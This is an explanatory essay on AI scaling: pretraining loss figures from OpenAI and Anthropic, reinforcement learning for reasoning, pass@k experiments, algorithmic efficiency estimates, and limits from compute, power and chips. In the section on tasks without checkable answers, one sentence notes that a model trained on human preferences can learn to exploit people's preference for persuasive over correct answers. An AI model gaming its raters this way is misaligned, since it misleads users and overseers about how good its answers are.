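In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, and said it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted. The improvement came mainly from scaling pretraining. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said the model used roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4.

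Even so, GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and much smaller models with reasoning training did better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025 and recommended GPT-4.1, which was as good or better at many tasks and far cheaper to run.

The scaling laws held for GPT-4.5, although people often cite it as the moment scaling failed. The laws predict loss, and the loss fell. GPT-4.5 failed as a product because its better predictions were not worth their price when OpenAI could get more ability from the same compute in other ways.

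### Loss and ability at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had few figures to check any of this on leading models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large amount of data. (Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space.) On this view, progress in pretraining is the main thing to watch.

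Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later with Anthropic's own losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to Pachocki's proposal to rely on it as a limit on how capable models may become, because loss does not account for reinforcement learning.

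The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reported many of the figures from Kaplan's charts. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
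| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so a Claude loss of 0.279 cannot be compared with a GPT loss of 0.876. The ability scores are not perfectly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public.

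Models from the same company can have similar losses but different scores. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o, despite its much larger pretraining run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but their scores rise by more than 10 points. An unreleased Claude model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238) and a lower score (175.8).

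*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A model that predicts text very well must have considerable ability, but post-training can add much more without changing the loss.

The figures support that conclusion, and the three OpenAI models with near-identical losses are almost a natural experiment. But the figures don't show that pretraining has stopped mattering. Raschka thinks pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. If so, o3's gains depended partly on the pretraining of GPT-4o's generation. The table lacks the most informative comparison, which would be GPT-4.5 with o3's reasoning training. The models at the bottom of each list have the lowest losses and the highest scores, but their developers improved pretraining and reinforcement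 learning at the same time, so these numbers don't show how much each contributed.

### Whether larger runs still pay

OpenAI's losses suggest a long pause in pretraining progress, followed by a rapid advance. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from post-training and reasoning. AI progress did not slow during the pause. According to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, its capability index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, in the middle of that period.

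OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining never plateaued and had just become boring compared with reasoning training.

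In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation of the steep line. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and could apply two years of accumulated research at once, on much more compute than its earlier runs had used. On this reading, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it far into the future would be a mistake.

The measurements could also be misleading. OpenAI tests its models on a fairly small sample of its own code, so the figures may not represent text in general. Its models don't all divide text into tokens the same way, which can affect the average. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. But Anthropic's losses, which come from different data, also fell faster in 2026, so an artefact probably doesn't fully explain the shape.

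The companies plotted these losses against dates, so none of them shows how much a larger run would help. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The closest thing to such a chart is a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders and a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new standards of ability, each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. Each of those models therefore used less than 170 times Chinchilla's compute, although the industry's spending had risen enormously in the more than four years since Chinchilla.

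Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so quickly that the compute in a training run is now a much worse guide to ability than loss is. Kaplan thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. It would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found something similar at a small scale. They trained models on different combinations of the model designs and training texts published each year from 2019 to 2025. Better texts were equivalent to up to 12 times the compute, and better designs to up to 3.7 times. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models by test scores instead of loss. The tests were fairly easy and the largest runs used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's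 compute, so the exact numbers may not hold for leading models.

Further work on pretraining clearly still improves models, but the public evidence suggests that refinement contributes at least as much as size. This supports the optimists' view that current methods still work, but gives little support to the simplest version of their case, in which developers only need to build bigger models.

It is harder to predict how much further ability will follow. METR's analysis, as 机器之心 describes it, found that growth in the capability index has not sped up nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss, so a given improvement in prediction does not produce a fixed gain in ability. Pachocki nevertheless makes a testable forecast. According to overfeed.news, he links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70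 and 0.68. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. At the 2026 rate, a successor would enter that range in early 2027.

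## Experiments on reasoning training and longer thinking

OpenAI made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o, though their pretraining loss was almost the same, by adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training also taught the model to make good use of more computation per question. Researchers have since tried to find out how much reasoning training and longer thinking can improve models, and whether they give a model new abilities or make existing ones more reliable.

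### How a model learns to reason

OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, but DeepSeek described its own method. Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model. The training program set a problem, and the model wrote 16 separate attempts, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). In the simplest version of the method, a checker gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates each attempt's "advantage", or how well it did compared with the others:

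advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The program then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and moves on to the next problem.

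The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Attempts that include a check or a second approach tend to succeed more often, so the model learns to write more of them. R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together during training.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains a limitation of this method. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the average score is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably.

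R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several more stages of training for R1, the version most people used. DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next it had the model generate solutions, kept the good ones, and trained on them and on non-reasoning material such as writing tasks. A second round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful.

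### How longer thinking helps

Besides writing a longer chain of thought, a model can use more computation on a question by making many attempts and choosing among them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results from this method on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o got 9% of the answers right with one attempt and 13% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer. The figures for o1 were 74% and 83%. It got 93% when it made 1,000 attempts and a separate scoring model ranked them.

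According to the Stanford slides, voting stops helping before 100 attempts. If a model's most common answer is wrong, more votes won't correct it. A reliable checker removes this limit. On problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000, which is above the gold-medal threshold.

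OpenAI also published two charts showing that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, one for compute used in reinforcement learning and one for compute used in thinking. OpenAI announced results for o3 in December 2024, which prompted Bengio to add a late note to the *International AI Safety Report*. On some tests of programming and scientific reasoning, o3 did better than many, but not all, human experts.

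Bengio thought inference scaling "may help overcome previous limitations". It makes models more expensive to use, but DeepSeek had already shown with R1 that researchers could reduce the cost. Bengio also cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 would do on open-ended work. He was right about the method's importance, since many developers were using it by February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

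### What a ceiling in the curve means

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for scaling laws for reinforcement learning like those for pretraining. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They changed one part of the training recipe at a time and tested each version on 1,000 problems not used in training.

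The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate that the curve approaches as training continues. M is the amount of compute needed to achieve half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, M is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds less than 4 points.

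Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000.

The ceiling applies only to one combination of model, problems and recipe, so it doesn't show a general limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer chains of thought and more problems per training step also raised it. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some flattening is inevitable, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

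The ceiling is hard to locate from a short run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that two formulas fitted the first 200 steps of two training runs almost equally well. One was the S-curve, and in the other, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points indefinitely. When they extended training to 350 steps, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the second formula, while the run on mathematics and programming flattened as the S-curve predicted.

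Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more effective. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where they could control everything a model had learned. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster during it. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, but if the pattern holds at larger scales, a developer whose gains from reinforcement learning have levelled off can make further progress by improving pretraining.

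### Ord's cost argument

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that the early gains from reinforcement learning took little compute for a reason that can't recur. Ord starts from OpenAI's two o1 charts, in which 100 times more thinking raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A chart for o3 supports this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

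Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, Ord concludes that matching the step that way would take roughly a million times more compute. One reason for the difference is that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it a single right-or-wrong score after thousands of tokens.

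Developers could accept such poor returns because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. According to a chart from xAI, its model Grok 4 was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining by July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from cheap scaling. After that, most gains would have to come from longer thinking, which users pay for each time they use the model.

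Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes two points. First, it argues that the high cost of longer thinking does not last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At a factor of 10, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

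Epoch AI's second objection is that there is little evidence for the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a standard one.

Ord's arithmetic about the small starting base is hard to dispute, and it means that developers can't repeat the increases of 2024 and 2025. The larger conclusion, that longer thinking is the only kind of scaling left, looks much weaker now. It depended on pretraining having stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than before. If Shen and colleagues' results carry over to large models, that progress would have made reinforcement learning more productive too.

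### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even if developers can afford more reinforcement learning, it may only bring out what a model learned in pretraining. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 80% and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 6% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained one will solve only the first, so the expected share of problems solved at least once (pass@256) falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

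*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved a share of the problems about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version did.

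Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. They concluded that current methods do not create new reasoning abilities. By contrast, models did gain abilities when they learned from a stronger model's written reasoning.

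Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. ProRL, another 2025 experiment, suggests that it can. According to Khatri and colleagues, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, and the trained model found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities.

Experiments in 2026 found that training can make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and can also help it solve problems it rarely solved before. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On most mathematics tests, the trained model did better than the original when each had one attempt per problem, but worse when each had 1,024. On BoxNet, a task the original rarely solved, the trained model solved 51% of problems within 1,024 attempts, compared with the original's 34%. In Shen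 and colleagues' chess experiments, reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly made the model more likely to choose correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

Agents might have more room to learn something new, because each step can depend on what they found in the last. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. On questions where the agent needed the result of one search to choose the next, the trained agent solved 81 out of 100 within 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the original. It solved five that the original had not, and failed one that the original had solved. This is weak evidence, because on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the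 agent gained three and lost three.

A rise in pass@k doesn't prove that an ability is new. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises this to once in 100. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts goes from about 10% to nearly 100%. This would look like a new ability, although the model could already solve the problem occasionally. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves just by changing how often it chooses the strategies it already has.

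Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much a model trained with reinforcement learning has to contribute to the original model's solutions to improve them. The original model solved 10.0% of AIME problems on a single attempt, and the trained model solved 19.3%. They then let the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. The substitutions made up only about 4% of the text but raised the score to 18.4%. When the only change was to make the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, it scored 13.2%.

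The original model could evidently carry out most of the steps and often needed help only in choosing which to take. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to make better use of what it knew. Help with choosing steps isn't trivial, though, since a chess beginner could play much better with advice on one move in 25.

The blind spot in training partly explains this, since a model that learns only from its own successes will mostly get better at things it can already do. Cai and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving models a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability, then applying reinforcement learning. They repeated the process three times, choosing harder problems as the models improved. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it slightly.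 However, the worked solutions came from a teacher model, and the developer of the world's best model has no better model to use as a teacher.

None of these pass@k experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. Leading developers train larger models for longer on many more kinds of problems, so the balance between gaining new abilities and making existing ones more reliable could be different in their models.

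### Tasks without a checkable answer

A computer can score a calculation or a program much more easily than a business plan or a novel. The difference would hardly matter if skill at checkable tasks carried over to everything else.

The first evidence from o1 was mixed. It beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects on MMLU, including many far from mathematics. On a set of very difficult science questions, its score rose from 60% to 93% in physics but only from 62% to 69% in biology. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers to open-ended requests, they strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version, for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

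More controlled experiments also show that gains transfer unevenly. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made the Qwen model better at programming, but not at everything. Predictions of further gains were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

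Most of these tests have answer keys, so they measure transfer from some checkable tasks to others. There is much less evidence on work that only people can judge. Developers can train on people's preferences, but people may prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one, and a model can learn to exploit that.

Epoch AI notes that much of the work since o1 and o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to new fields, rather than relying on transfer alone. This can bring rapid progress where developers can build suitable tasks and a good way to score them. It is less promising for jobs where success takes years to show or experts disagree about what counts as success.

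### Scaling, refinement or a breakthrough

Most of the evidence suggests that reasoning training was a refinement, not a breakthrough. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the original models could already solve the same problems as the trained ones, given enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model had solved only after reinforcement learning. When allowed 64 attempts, the original model solved all 29 too. Khatri and colleagues built their best recipe by combining existing methods.

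A correct solution among 256 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which one it is. When there is no way to check answers, a model that is usually right on its first attempt can do work that the original model could not. Reasoning training also made longer thinking much more worthwhile, which gave developers a new way to use compute. For forecasting the pace of progress, this matters more than whether reasoning training counts as a breakthrough.

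The sceptics' best evidence is that reinforcement learning depends on occasional success, so it gives a model no obvious way to learn something it never gets right, such as a kind of reasoning missing from everything it has read. Optimists can reply that a model that masters one level of difficulty will start to succeed occasionally at the next, and can then learn from those successes. AI has recently proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians, which shows that current methods can go well beyond known solutions, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed. To test which view is right, a developer could train a leading model on steadily harder problems without a teacher and check whether it keeps solving ones that the original model could not solve in any practical number of attempts.

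## Where past gains came from and whether the inputs can keep growing

A scaling experiment keeps the training recipe fixed and varies the resources. Developers change both at once, so they can't tell from a better model alone whether extra compute or better methods contributed more. Forecasters need to know, because compute depends on chips, electricity and money, which could run short while researchers still have plenty of ideas.

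### Dividing the credit

Researchers measure improvements in training methods by the compute they save. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain test score, and a year later a better method needs only 250. Algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. If the developer also triples its compute to 3,000 units, the new model should be as good as one trained with the old method on 12,000 units. Its "effective compute" is therefore 12,000 units, 12 times the original amount. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 56% of the growth (ln 4 ÷ ln 12) and extra compute for 44%.

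Developers rarely retrain an old model with a new recipe, so researchers usually have to infer the savings from published results. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They modified the Chinchilla formula for loss so that each parameter and each token of training text counts for more each year. The two kinds of saving combine, so if parameters became worth twice as much every 24 months and text every 12 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months even with a fixed compute budget.

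The estimated doubling time for the efficiency of methods was 8.4 months, which means efficiency grows about 2.7 times each year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to yearly growth of 6.3 times at the fast end and 1.8 times at the slow end.

Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold, so it accounts for a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. When Ho and colleagues instead estimated how much each factor had reduced prediction error, they attributed a larger share, 60% to 95%, to scaling. Better methods contributed about 7% of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

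These estimates are less reliable than they look. No pair of models in the data shows a saving close to 22,000-fold. Models also grew larger as methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. The formula assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods, an assumption Anson Ho has since called "clearly false". In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho accepts that correcting it could reduce the estimated rate by as much as a factor of nine.

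### A few changes that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to transformers from the LSTM (the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017), cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better training text and other changes they didn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

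Most of the missing gain appeared in larger models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens. Extrapolating these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 implies a gain of 352 times from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. Chinchilla's better division of compute between parameters and text contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

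These estimates are some of the best evidence on whether the transformer was a refinement or a breakthrough, since the answer depends on how recurrent networks would have done with the same resources. LSTM developers in 2023 would have needed an estimated 352 times the compute to match the transformer's predictive accuracy. Because the compute of notable models was growing about fourfold a year, those developers would have been roughly four years behind and falling further back. On this evidence, more resources would eventually have brought the same accuracy, but might have been too expensive for anyone to pay for.

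The figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the 2023 estimate. Nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

If the result holds, most of the gains in this period came from one new architecture rather than from a steady accumulation of small improvements, as refinement is usually pictured. That architecture kept producing gains for years because developers kept making it larger. This would also explain why Ho and colleagues saw no slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may similarly depend on new architectures, which is close to the sceptics' position. An optimist can reply that the existing architecture is still producing gains.

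It also follows that "threefold a year" need not mean that researchers find anything new each year. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. If a developer trained ever larger models of this kind without changing the design, their efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

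### Later estimates, and the part played by data

Most later estimates are higher than Ho's first one. Epoch AI lists studies, mainly of pretraining, whose central estimates range from 3 to 20 times a year, with uncertainty ranges spanning about 1.1 to 300. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Ho says this guess might change from day to day.

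*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, gives an even higher estimate: the compute needed to match an *existing* level of ability falls about 60-fold each year. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation spreads existing abilities quickly but does little to help the leading developer.

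*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that algorithmic efficiency rose about threefold a year, measured by the cost of running models rather than training them. Two estimates for training are similar, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the three figures don't independently confirm one another because they measure different things.

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little the basic design has changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet Epoch AI notes that the two are not very different as algorithms. Scale-dependent gains could explain part of this. Better training text could explain more, and it fits particularly well with recent years, when abilities improved without much growth in the compute used for individual training runs.

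Patel and Han found larger gains from training text than from model design, but measured a combined improvement of only 1.57 times a year between 2019 and 2025. Their models were too small to benefit from changes that help larger models, and they did not test synthetic data. They also argue that better designs were valuable mainly for reasons other than saving compute. Many changes kept very large training runs from failing or running out of memory, a benefit that small-scale efficiency measurements don't capture.

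Reasoning training was another large improvement, as big as the transformer on some tests and equivalent to using roughly ten times the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. So past progress came from a lot of scaling, a couple of unusually valuable ideas, and years of data work that few people would call a breakthrough.

### How fast compute is growing

The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, but has risen only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

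Training compute could grow faster than the supply of chips partly because training runs became longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects this contribution to end around 2027. A developer that trains for too long loses to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. If compute grew fivefold a year and longer runs supplied a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale, it would grow about 2.9-fold a year without them (5^(2/3)).

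The leading companies also took a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the total in use by the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

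### The 2024 projection against the largest known runs

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* projected that, if trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published when the report was written, using methods 3 to 20 times more efficient.

The Decoder describes 2 × 10^29 FLOP as 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, which implies that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. From that baseline, the projection is 8 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the *New York Times* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP.

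That is almost 50 times GPT-4's compute, which falls narrowly within the projected range, near the low end. If the baseline were twice as large, the range would start at 1.6 × 10^27, and no known run would have reached it. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's compute per model grew about threefold a year, well below the fivefold trend.

The projection for methods is harder to check. A threefold yearly gain compounds to about 17-fold over the two years and seven months from May 2024, which is within the projected range, but Ho's guess of tenfold a year compounds to nearly 400-fold. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the range was too low. Those models had less than five times GPT-4's compute, so if methods had improved only 20-fold, their effective compute would be at most 100 times GPT-4's. That is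 about one step between GPT generations, which seems too small for the difference in ability.

The size of the largest training run can be a misleading measure of progress, as Grok 4 shows. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Other companies were using much of their compute for experiments to find better ways to train models.

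### Electricity, chips and memory

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether developers could keep increasing training compute about fourfold a year. It considered electricity, chip production, data and the "latency wall", a speed limit set by unavoidable delays in the calculations. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chips as the main obstacles.

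A run of that size would use about 200 times GPT-6 Astra's compute. To get there in four years, training compute would have to grow 3.8-fold a year, faster than OpenAI has managed since GPT-4.

To get enough electricity, the largest training runs would need far larger data centres than exist today, or several sites working together. In a study with EPRI, the power industry's research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The biggest AI data centres are now approaching 1 gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. The PYMNTS article *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported an earlier projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would use 2 million chips, draw 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion.

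Larger data centres usually take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the construction time for a very large data centre at one to three years. Long construction times force investors to commit money before they know how well the previous generation of models worked.

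So far, however, companies have built faster than that analysis projected. It projected that Meta would finish its Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest site, xAI's Colossus 2. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build. Since 2024, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

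A new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, so manufacturers can't respond quickly when demand jumps. Memory is a similar constraint. AI chips need a lot of fast memory to hold a model's weights and the text it is working on, and the companies that make this memory also supply phone and computer makers.

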